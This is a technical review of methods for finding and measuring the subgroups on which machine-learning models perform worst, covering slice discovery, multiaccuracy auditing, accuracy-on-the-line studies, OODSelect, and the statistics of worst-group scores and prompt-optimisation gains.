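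Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested the method on about 12,000 photographs in which experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. It produced 102 descriptions, 74% of which matched a known failure, and found 90% of the known failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, 36% of which matched, and found 71%. The test was easier than real use because the researchers removed stray errors by replacing every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer. A language model also judged which descriptions matched. The method relied mostly on failures that a language model could anticipate. By the top-ten measure, conditions from general knowledge scored 0.62 alone, those from the captions scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73.

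### Do people draw the right conclusions from a cluster?

Johnson and colleagues ran a user study with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of up to 20 photographs in which a detector had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a train. The sets came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of the detector's errors. For each set, the student described a group on which the detector might do badly. The researchers then looked for photographs that matched the description. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that object overall.

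The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each cluster. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters, and each gave a different description for 30%.

A clear common theme did not make a description more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the clusters from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose the detector missed the broccoli in all 20 photographs in a cluster of broccoli on pizza. The detector may still find broccoli on most other pizzas, because the algorithm picked out the photographs where the detector failed.

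### Training an auditor

An evaluator can also train a second model, called an auditor, to predict where the first one goes wrong. Li and colleagues' regression predicts the size of the loss. The auditor in Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, predicts the signed error f(x) − y, where f(x) is the model's predicted probability and y is the true answer, 0 or 1. They choose a class C of functions c(x) with values between −1 and 1. The model is multiaccurate to within α if

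E[c(X) · (f(X) − Y)] ≤ α for every c in C

To cover a group, C must include the function that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and its negative. The condition then limits the average signed error in the group to α/w in either direction, where w is the group's share of the population. If α is 0.01, the average prediction for a group with a 20% share can be off by at most 5 percentage points. For a group with a 1% share, the limit is 100 points, which any prediction meets. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst group's calibration error without weighting it by the group's size.

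A small average error doesn't make the predictions accurate. A model that gives everyone in a group a probability of 0.5 has no average error if half of them are positive, but its predictions are useless. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the error rate for groups in which some function in C nearly matches the labels. Let t(x) be 1 for members of the group with y = 0, −1 for members with y = 1, and 0 for everyone else. Inside the group, t(x)·(f(x) − y) equals |f(x) − y|. If some c in C differs from t by at most τ on average, then the expected value of |f(X) − Y|, counting only cases in the group, is at most α + τ. Every misclassified case has |f(x) − y| of at least 1/2, so

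error rate in the group ≤ 2(α + τ)/w

With α and τ both 0.01 and a share of 20%, the error rate is at most 20%.

Multicalibration is a stricter condition, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It applies to each score v separately. Among members of a group S who receive the score v, the share of positive cases must be close to v:

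|E[Y | X in S, f(X) = v] − v| ≤ α

(The formal definition makes an exception for scores that few members of the group receive.) Suppose a hospital gives 100 older patients a relapse risk of 20% and another 100 a risk of 80%, and 40 of the first hundred and 60 of the second relapse. The average risk and the relapse rate are both 50%, so the score passes the multiaccuracy test for older patients, but it fails the multicalibration test. A hospital that used it to plan follow-up visits would neglect many of the patients who relapse.

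To audit a model for multiaccuracy, the evaluator trains the auditor h on labelled cases to predict f(x) − y and then averages h(x)·(f(x) − y) over new cases. If the average exceeds α, the model fails the audit, and the cases with the largest values of h show where it is biased. If the model passes, the guarantee covers only groups that the auditor could have found. When the auditor's learning method reliably finds the best function in C, a pass means that every group in C meets the condition, up to sampling error. The number of cases needed grows with (d + log(1/δ))/α², where δ is the allowed chance of failure and d, for a finite class, is the logarithm of its size. Enlarging the class from a thousand functions to a million doubles d, which at most doubles the number of cases, while halving α quadruples it.

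This guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that the guarantee may hold for a different class than the one an auditor searches. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that such methods typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* reports that estimating an existing model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model. An outside auditor may therefore have a harder task than the developer.

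An auditor can find failures with much less data. Kim and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female and audited it with 855 of the Gender Shades portraits, without giving the auditor skin-type labels. On 415 other portraits, the network's initial error rate was 9.9% overall and 39.8% for darker-skinned women. In the first round, the auditor gave its highest scores to portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned women and its lowest to portraits of men in suits. After a correction based on that round, the highest scores went to darker-skinned women. After five rounds, their error rate had fallen to 12.5%, which shows that the auditor had found a real pattern. As with Domino, an embedding from a separate network worked better than the audited network's own layers.

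### Confirming a discovered group

The simplest protection against chance findings is to search one part of the data and check the result on another. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) illustrates the need for this with tests of language models on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. It reports that SliceLine, another combination search, found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, but none of the text features tested as explanations held up. The most promising, a high density of phrases that name people or things, had an effect of −0.36 in the data used for the search and −0.05 in the held-out data. Its p-value was 0.008 before correction for the 34 candidates and 0.28 after. The first estimate was probably much too large, though the true effect may not be zero.

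*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that lets an auditor keep changing the search as results come in. Suppose a developer claims at least 90% accuracy in every group above a certain size. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group and draws a random new case from it. The auditor then multiplies the stake by the probability of the result if accuracy were, say, 70%, divided by its probability if accuracy were 90%. An error triples the stake (30%/10%), and a correct answer multiplies it by 7/9. The expected factor is 1 if the group's accuracy is exactly 90% (0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1), and below 1 if it is higher.

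If the claim is true, the stake therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how the auditor chooses groups or when they stop. An auditor who reaches 20 can reject the claim at the 5% level. Three errors in a row are enough, as are three errors and one correct answer. Failing to reach 20 does not certify the model. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit can certify a model only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group.

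A good description of a group makes it much easier to collect new cases from it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates that random sampling from the whole population takes 100 times as many cases as sampling directly from a group with a 1% share. To get 200 cases from such a group, an evaluator would need about 20,000 random ones. With a description such as "stop signs in snow", the evaluator can photograph 200 directly.

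### Tables, images and text

Combination search suits tables because it describes groups with rules about columns, which a computer can apply to new rows without judgment. For images, clustering or proposed descriptions work better, but someone has to decide which new images match. Johnson and colleagues could not check 44 of their students' 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each.

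For text, an evaluator can either record features such as length or the density of names and search their combinations, or cluster embeddings. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a person who confirms whether texts belong to a suspected group, and uses the answers to choose which texts to ask about next. It tests this method on models that detect toxic comments. A trained auditor can work with all three kinds of data if it has a suitable embedding, but it usually gives each case only a score, so the evaluator must work out what the high-scoring cases have in common.

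## Does a better average predict a better worst case?

Searching for groups on which a model fails takes time and often new data. A developer who only needs to pick the best of several models could skip the search if the model with the best average also did best in every group and after every shift in the data. Researchers have tested whether this happens by training hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and comparing each one's held-out average with its accuracy on other cases.

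### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out cases from its training distribution and on cases from a second distribution, then plotted one against the other. The points lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

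Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line in raw accuracy would soon pass those limits. The table lists R², the share of variation the line explains, for some of the shifts.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
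| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most relevant to worst-case evaluation because the shifted score was each model's accuracy in its worst region. The average predicted that score almost perfectly.

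Even a perfect linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift preserves only the models' ranking. Miller and colleagues simulate a shift with a slope of 0.7 and almost no offset. On that line, models with in-distribution accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% score about 82%, 88% and 95% after the shift. The ranking is unchanged, but the best model's error rate rises from 1% to 5%. A hospital that requires 90% accuracy would accept the 95% model based on its average accuracy, but that model would score only about 88% after the shift.

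The line is also a weaker guide when two models have similar averages. With an R² of 0.984, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation about 13% as large as that of the models' shifted accuracies. If the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, two models with the same average will typically differ by one or two points after the shift. The experiments compared crude models with advanced ones, but developers often have to choose between models only a point or two apart.

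Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines occur. Suppose that cases from two equally common classes scatter around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let a shift move the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to γσ. The new accuracy satisfies

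Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The first term gives every model the same line. The second depends on how far a model's weights point in the direction of the shift. It is small when d is large, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights fixed beforehand. The argument fails if someone who knows the models chooses Δ. A worst-case evaluator does something similar by using a model's errors to search for its worst subpopulation. A line for shifts chosen in advance is therefore limited evidence about the worst case.

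### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours, models that were 95% accurate in-distribution scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs gave an R² of only 0.44. Pretraining sometimes moved models off the line too, as it may have done for CLIP in the satellite comparison described earlier.

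In some cases the relation reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The pattern vanished when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found reversals on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Researchers who keep only the version of each model with the best in-distribution score discard the versions that would reveal a reversal.

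Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, compared models' accuracy on a majority group with their accuracy on a minority group. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, with a typical training mix of 90% majority and 10% minority. In three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, the label had a spurious correlation with another feature. Models trained on these datasets fell along a crescent-shaped curve, even on the probit scale. Minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose along one part of the curve, but the two rose together along another. In the three datasets without a spurious correlation, the relation was linear on the probit scale. When Liang and colleagues strengthened the correlation while holding the number of training images fixed, the curve bent more.

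With a 90:10 mix of majority and minority examples, the average rises whenever a one-point gain in majority accuracy lowers minority accuracy by less than nine points. A developer who picks the model with the best average can therefore lose a lot of minority accuracy without noticing. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting the candidates' accuracies on the two groups against each other before choosing, which requires group labels.

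Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which land use type correlated with region, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the shifted test. The relation stayed positive when the labels were clean, and was positive but weaker when early stopping or other limits kept the networks from fitting all the wrong labels.

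Their explanation is that a model can memorise a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the answer. It gives a little weight to each of many such features, which does little harm until a shift moves many of them in a direction that increases the model's error. In their linear simulations with some wrong labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because it also added wrong labels to memorise. A corruption rate of one half is extreme, so the satellite experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it matters in practice.

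Researchers also disagree about why accuracy on shifted test sets is so often linearly related to average held-out accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shifted test sets lack the kinds of shift that make spurious correlations harmful. If so, the linear relationship shows only that the shifts in these benchmarks are mild.

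### OODSelect

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches an existing shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) had already built one such subset for CIFAR-10.

1. Train many different models on the same data, and record each one's in-distribution accuracy. The number ranged from 710 for a set of online comments to 4,200 for a set of photographs.
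2. Run every model on every case in the shifted test set. Put the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per case, where Z_ij is 1 if model i gets case j right and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give each case j a weight s_j between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the subset is then the weighted mean of its row.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

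 corr(in-distribution accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

The correlation is across models, after a probit transformation of both accuracies. The second term keeps the subset close to S in size. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the subset and 20% to pick the best settings, then measured the correlation on the remaining 20%.

For Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on photographs from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 test photographs and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000, or 16%. The chest X-ray models, which predicted whether an image showed any abnormality, were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, although a table in the appendix gives −0.46 for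 a subset of the same size.

The next table uses the appendix figures to show, for each test set, the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed, meaning its correlation is −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few very bad models can't dominate it.

| Test set | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
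|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

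Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. This is true for the comments and X-rays, but for PACS and hospital 5, better models still tended to rank higher on the subset. For the 1,000 photographs from Terra Incognita, the rank correlation is only −0.22.

Rank correlations also weaken the case for accuracy on the line. The rank correlation is 0.60 over all the photographs in Terra Incognita. If the accuracies are roughly normal after the probit transformation, then for two randomly chosen models, the one with higher in-distribution accuracy also has higher test accuracy about 71% of the time. For hospital 5, where the rank correlation is 0.48, the figure is about 67%.

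### Are the subsets real groups?

Because the method searches for a reversal, finding one among the models used in the search would be weak evidence. Results on held-out models are much better evidence, because a subset that reversed the order of some models only by chance would not reverse the order of others. Salaudeen and colleagues also chose the subset using some families of architectures and tested it on other families. On the X-rays, this weakened the reversal but did not remove it. Random subsets almost always gave positive correlations, so the subsets' smaller size does not explain the reversal.

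Their other main control, the cases that most models get wrong, is less convincing. It is meant to rule out that the subsets are just difficult or mislabelled cases. For small subsets, its correlation was usually exactly zero, probably because every model got every case wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. For larger subsets, it was sometimes clearly negative, reaching −0.44 on 7,500 X-rays, and the rank correlation was −0.74 on 2,500 images from hospital 5.

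On mislabelled test cases, a better model would score lower even without any spurious correlation. In a two-class task, a model that classifies 90% of these cases correctly matches only 10% of their recorded labels, while a model that classifies 80% correctly matches 20%. OODSelect would tend to pick such cases, and experts would have to check the labels to exclude them.

A difference in thresholds could have a similar effect. If the better X-ray models report abnormalities less readily, they will miss more of them, and a subset made up mostly of abnormal X-rays will reverse the models' ranking. This explanation is less likely for the subset of 55,000, because 39% of its images are normal, close to the 38% in the full set.

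Salaudeen and colleagues call the subsets semantically coherent, but the evidence for this is weak. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, which shows that the search is consistent but not what the cases have in common. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the rejected ones include centred bobcats in daylight, which is a plausible pattern. In the X-rays, one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lung) is more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%), but the difference is too small for a doctor to use to recognise the patients concerned. The researchers also had AI models describe the subsets, but one description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic", and they concluded that this method was not reliable.

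They recommend using the subsets as test sets in their own right. But a subset chosen because good models make errors on it can favor bad models. On the Terra Incognita subset, some models scored near or below chance, so random guessing could beat them. A developer would do better to treat the subset as a sign of a possible weakness and confirm it on new cases, as with any other discovered group.

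### Can the best model be the worst for 75% of cases?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in an MIT News article that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The ends of that range match the sizes of the subsets for PACS and the X-rays.

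The size of such a subset can be misleading. Suppose two models, C and D, have the following results on 1,000 cases.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 700 |
| Only C right | 150 |
| Only D right | 50 |
| Both wrong | 100 |

Of 1,000 cases, model C gets 85% right and model D gets 75%. Removing the 150 cases that only C gets right leaves 850, of which D gets 750 right and C gets 700. C is then the worse model "for 85% of the data", although D beats it on only 5% of the original cases. Removing cases this way can reverse the ranking of any two models, as long as each is right on some case that the other gets wrong.

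The task is harder for OODSelect because one subset must reverse the ranking of many models, including models not used to choose it. But X-rays that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, still enlarge the subset without changing the ranking. So 75% is an upper limit on the share of X-rays that better models tend to get wrong more often, and the true share could be much smaller.

A negative correlation also doesn't mean that the best model in-distribution is the worst on the subset. The rank correlation on the 55,000 X-rays is −0.32. At that level, if two models are picked at random, the one that does better in-distribution does worse on the subset about 61% of the time, again assuming roughly normal accuracies. The claim has more support on smaller subsets, where the figure is about 84% for 50,000 X-rays (70%) and about 96% for 30,000 (42%). The PACS subset gives no support,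 because models that did better in-distribution also tended to rank higher on it.

The lowest-ranked model on a subset may still be accurate. In Camelyon17, every model stayed above chance on the selected cases. The results on X-rays and comments give good support to the narrower conclusion that a strong overall correlation can hide kinds of case on which models that are better on average do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious in the conference proceedings abstract, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation. Another version has "often" instead.

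### Large pretrained models

The reversals come from models trained or fine-tuned on the dataset being tested, and may not occur in large models used without such training. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which match images with text, on their image datasets without fine-tuning. On the selected subsets, the correlations were all positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This may be because the models had not learned the shortcuts in the training sets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking the positive correlations as proof of robustness, because both sets of cases may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

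More recent work suggests that one kind of difficult test can't substitute for another. *OODBench* (2026) tests large vision-language models on out-of-distribution images. Its measure of how performance changes on those images correlated at −0.65 with the same measure on images that were merely hard. Random sets of hard images all correlated with the hard set at above 0.9. Results on two shifted test sets can also correlate because better models do better on both. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of the results that in-distribution performance explains before comparing test sets.

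Worst-group accuracy may not predict the worst case any better than average accuracy does. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label shifts after training. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the shift did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy after it. Five runs are too few to rule out a useful relation, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

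## How far can a worst-group score from finite data be trusted?

In the earlier example of models A and B, model B's worst-group accuracy of 85% was measured on only the 100 test cases in group 3. Another 100 cases from the same group would probably give a different figure. Worst-group scores have this problem more often than averages do, because the groups where models fail are often small. The lowest of several imprecise scores is also too low on average.

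### Small groups

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, its measured accuracy on n random cases from that group has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). In about 95% of such samples, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of p. At 80% accuracy, 100 cases give a margin of about ±8 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and a margin of ±2 points requires about 1,540. If the group makes up 1% of the population, getting that many requires about 154,000 random cases from the whole population.

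A test that is large enough for the average can give almost no information about a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* gives the example of an audit that passes a system only if the evidence shows a failure rate below 5%. The system fails in 15% of cases in a group with a 1% share and in 2% of all other cases. An audit of 400 random cases passes it 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost every time. The auditor would need 312 cases from the group, or 31,200 random cases, to have an 80% chance of passing the group when its failure rate is acceptable. Even a group with a 10% share contributes about 40 cases to an audit of 400. If that group fails 5% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 40 cases will include no failures, so 40 cases without a failure are not enough to pass it.

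The usual margin of error is wrong in very small groups. If a model gets ten cases out of ten right, the formula gives 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for accuracy, runs from 72% to 100%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed cases, has the same problem as the formula, because resampling ten correct answers always gives ten correct answers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that bootstrap intervals for differences between groups are off-centre and too narrow when some counts are small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian interval instead when any count is in single digits. The software package *meval* (2025) switches to a different interval for AUROC in groups of 50 or fewer.

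### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a model is 80% accurate in every group. By chance, some groups will score above 80% and others below it, so the minimum will be below 80%. The table gives the expected minimum under the normal approximation.

| Number of groups | Expected minimum, 100 cases per group | Expected minimum, 400 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 78% |
| 10 | 74% | 77% |
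| 100 | 70% | 75% |

The bias is largest when the groups are about equally hard. If one group is far worse than the rest, it will have the lowest score in almost any sample, so the worst-group score is nearly unbiased. This difference in bias can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that model E is 80% accurate in all four groups, while model F is 78% accurate in one group and 95% accurate in the other three. With 100 cases per group, the expected worst-group score is 76% for E and 78% for F, so F will tend to score higher even though its true worst-group accuracy is two points lower.

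In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied how worst-group accuracy changes as the number of groups grows. They redrew photographs of birds, plants, aircraft and other subjects in 20 visual styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting, and treated each class-style pair as a group. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style. They compared seven training methods on tasks with 4 to 144 groups. On the aircraft and texture datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero when there were many groups, while average accuracy stayed fairly high.

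For m groups whose scores vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, they give the expected minimum as

μ − σ·√(2·ln m)

The formula overstates the drop, especially when there are few groups. For four groups with 100 cases each, it gives 73% instead of 76%.

Noise can explain only part of the fall to zero. Each class in the texture dataset has 120 images in each style, of which 30% are for testing, so a group has at most about 36 test images. If the true accuracy were 80% in every group, the lowest of 144 such groups would score about 62% on average. The rest of the fall must come from groups on which the models really were poor. Mussard and colleagues also increased the number of classes and styles at the same time, which changes the task. When they trained models on equal numbers of cases from every group, worst-group accuracy on the aircraft images rose from 53% with 4 groups to 69%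 with 16, then fell to 21% with 64.

A proposed steadier score, top-M worst-group accuracy, is the mean over the M groups with the lowest accuracy. With ten equally good groups of 100 cases each, the mean of the lowest three would be 75.7% on average, compared with 73.8% for the minimum. The score is less biased than the minimum, but still biased, and with only four groups, averaging the lowest three leaves out just one group. Mussard and colleagues used the score to choose training settings but still reported the minimum as the final result. With 64 groups, settings chosen by the lowest three gave higher worst-group test accuracy than settings chosen by the minimum in five of six datasets. With 16 groups, they did so in three of six.

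The largest gap between groups has the same problem, because it subtracts a minimum that is too low from a maximum that is too high. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found an upward bias in all six summaries of group differences they examined. In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate in each of 100 groups of 50 cases. The true gap is zero, but by the normal approximation the observed gap would average about 28 percentage points.

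Lum and colleagues recommend measuring differences by the variance of the group scores, because its bias is easy to remove:

corrected variance = observed variance − mean of the groups' squared standard errors

A bootstrap interval for this quantity needs a second correction. Each resampled score contains the noise of the original sample plus the noise of the resampling, so the evaluator has to subtract about twice as much. In 1,000 attempts in the simulation with equal groups, 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance without the second correction, but did so 99.7% of the time with it. For a model that predicts income from census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed by race and by age, while the corrected ones were consistent with no difference. Lum and colleagues give no correction for the minimum, whose bias has no such simple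 formula.

### Testing gains in worst-group accuracy

A developer who tries many versions of a system and reports the best one adds a second selection to that of the lowest group score. Noise makes the best measured gain too high, just as it makes the lowest group score too low. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied both selections together in prompt optimisation, where a program writes many versions of a language model's instructions and keeps the one that works best.

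They tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model by current standards, on three benchmarks: detecting toxicity in comments that mention one of eight identities (CivilComments), detecting contradictions between sentences from ten genres (MultiNLI), and detecting toxic comments in six languages. Within each group they measured balanced accuracy, here the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. On each benchmark, they compared an initial prompt with 9 to 25 prompts from optimisers and with 11 one-line edits that only made the model more or less strict.

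To find out how large a gain chance would produce, they used a paired bootstrap based on the economist Halbert White's Reality Check:

1. Draw a new test set from the real one, with replacement, keeping the number of cases for each group and label. Use the same draw for every prompt.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain in worst-group accuracy over the initial prompt, and subtract the gain it had on the real test set. What remains is noise.
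3. Record the largest remainder among the N prompts.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times. The mean of the recorded values is the gain to expect from the best of N prompts if none is truly better than the initial one. The share of them that reach the observed gain is the p-value.

The prompts tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so treating their scores as independent would give the wrong baseline. Scoring every prompt on the same draw avoids this.

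| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain in worst-group accuracy | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Best gain expected by chance | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| How often the worst group stays the worst when resampled | 47% | 91% | 93% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. Marchenko and Somov checked whether splitting the test into groups had hidden a real improvement. None of the prompts significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five lowered it. The prompts did change the model's behaviour, since 31 of them significantly changed its accuracy on whichever class it handled worse, but they mostly traded errors on toxic comments for errors on harmless ones.

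CivilComments also had the least stable minimum. For a typical prompt, the same group came last in fewer than half of the resamples, and four of the eight identities came last under at least one prompt. The minimum was biased downward by about 1.3 points there and about 0.1 points on the other two benchmarks. Every group had the same number of cases, so small groups do not explain these results. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) describes similar instability in another score, how often a set of predicted answers includes the right one. When each of four groups had its own threshold, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations. The paper therefore reports the lowest score without naming the group.

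The number of groups affects the results even when the groups are random. Marchenko and Somov randomly divided the MultiNLI cases, with their existing predictions, into groups. When the whole test was one group, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts had significant gains, but with ten random groups, none did. The average gain was as large as before, but each group had a tenth of the cases, so the confidence intervals were about √10, or 3.2, times as wide. Grouping by the real genres gave two significant gains. One likely reason is that the same genre, articles about language from the magazine *Verbatim*, scored worst under every prompt, so the minimum always came from the same cases.

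### When the worst group changes

On the multilingual benchmark, the minimum understated an improvement. Under the initial prompt, the model's balanced accuracy was lowest on Amharic, at 72.1%, and was 77.7% on German. One optimised prompt raised Amharic significantly, by 6.1 points to 78.2%, but German fell to 74.5% and became the minimum. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. In general, the minimum can't gain more than the initially worst group does, because the new minimum is at most that group's new score.

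Greater strictness does not explain the Amharic gain. The optimised prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments with a false alarm rate of 29%, while one of the one-line edits caught 76% with a false alarm rate of 30%.

If German accuracy really is 74.5%, that is the lowest accuracy any of these users will get, and a developer who wants to guarantee a minimum should care about it. The fall on German may be partly noise, since it was not significant after correction for testing six languages. A developer who wants to help Amharic speakers needs the change in Amharic accuracy instead. The two measures can favor different prompts. A second optimized prompt raised the minimum by 3.4 points and Amharic by 5.5, so it was better than the first on one measure and worse on the other.

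Marchenko and Somov then tested two other models of similar accuracy with all four optimised prompts that had significantly improved the initially worst group. The table gives the change in that group's balanced accuracy, in points.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic, first prompt | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Amharic, second prompt | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| MultiNLI verbatim, first prompt | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
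| MultiNLI verbatim, second prompt | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over, and three of the four combinations of MultiNLI prompt and model in the last two rows showed significant losses. Choosing the best prompts on Gemma would make their gains shrink on new data but would not turn them into significant losses, so the prompts seem to have corrected errors specific to Gemma. Four gains on two benchmarks are too few to show how often this happens, and larger models may respond differently. Such results are also hard to predict. Of the 18 predictions that Marchenko and Somov registered before collecting the relevant data, five held, four held in part and nine failed.

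### Larger samples and wider intervals

The most dependable remedy is to collect more cases from the small groups. In a stratified sample, the evaluator draws a set number from each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did approximately with their portraits. For ten groups, a margin of ±2 points in each at 80% accuracy takes about 15,400 cases. The evaluator has to know each case's group before choosing it, which is easy for language but hard for a type of hip fracture that only a radiologist can identify. As with Waterbirds, the evaluator must also reweight the groups to estimate the population average.

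Comparing two models takes fewer cases than measuring either one when both are tested on the same cases. If two models score 80% and 85% on the same 100 cases and disagree on only nine, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, compared with 5.4 points if each model were tested on a separate set of 100 cases.

A simpler option is to leave out groups below a minimum size, which *meval* allows. This removes the noisiest scores but may also remove the group on which the model fails. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical models, instead flags such groups and reports the smallest difference the test could have detected. The reader can then see that finding no significant difference in a small group is not evidence that the model performs equally well on that group.

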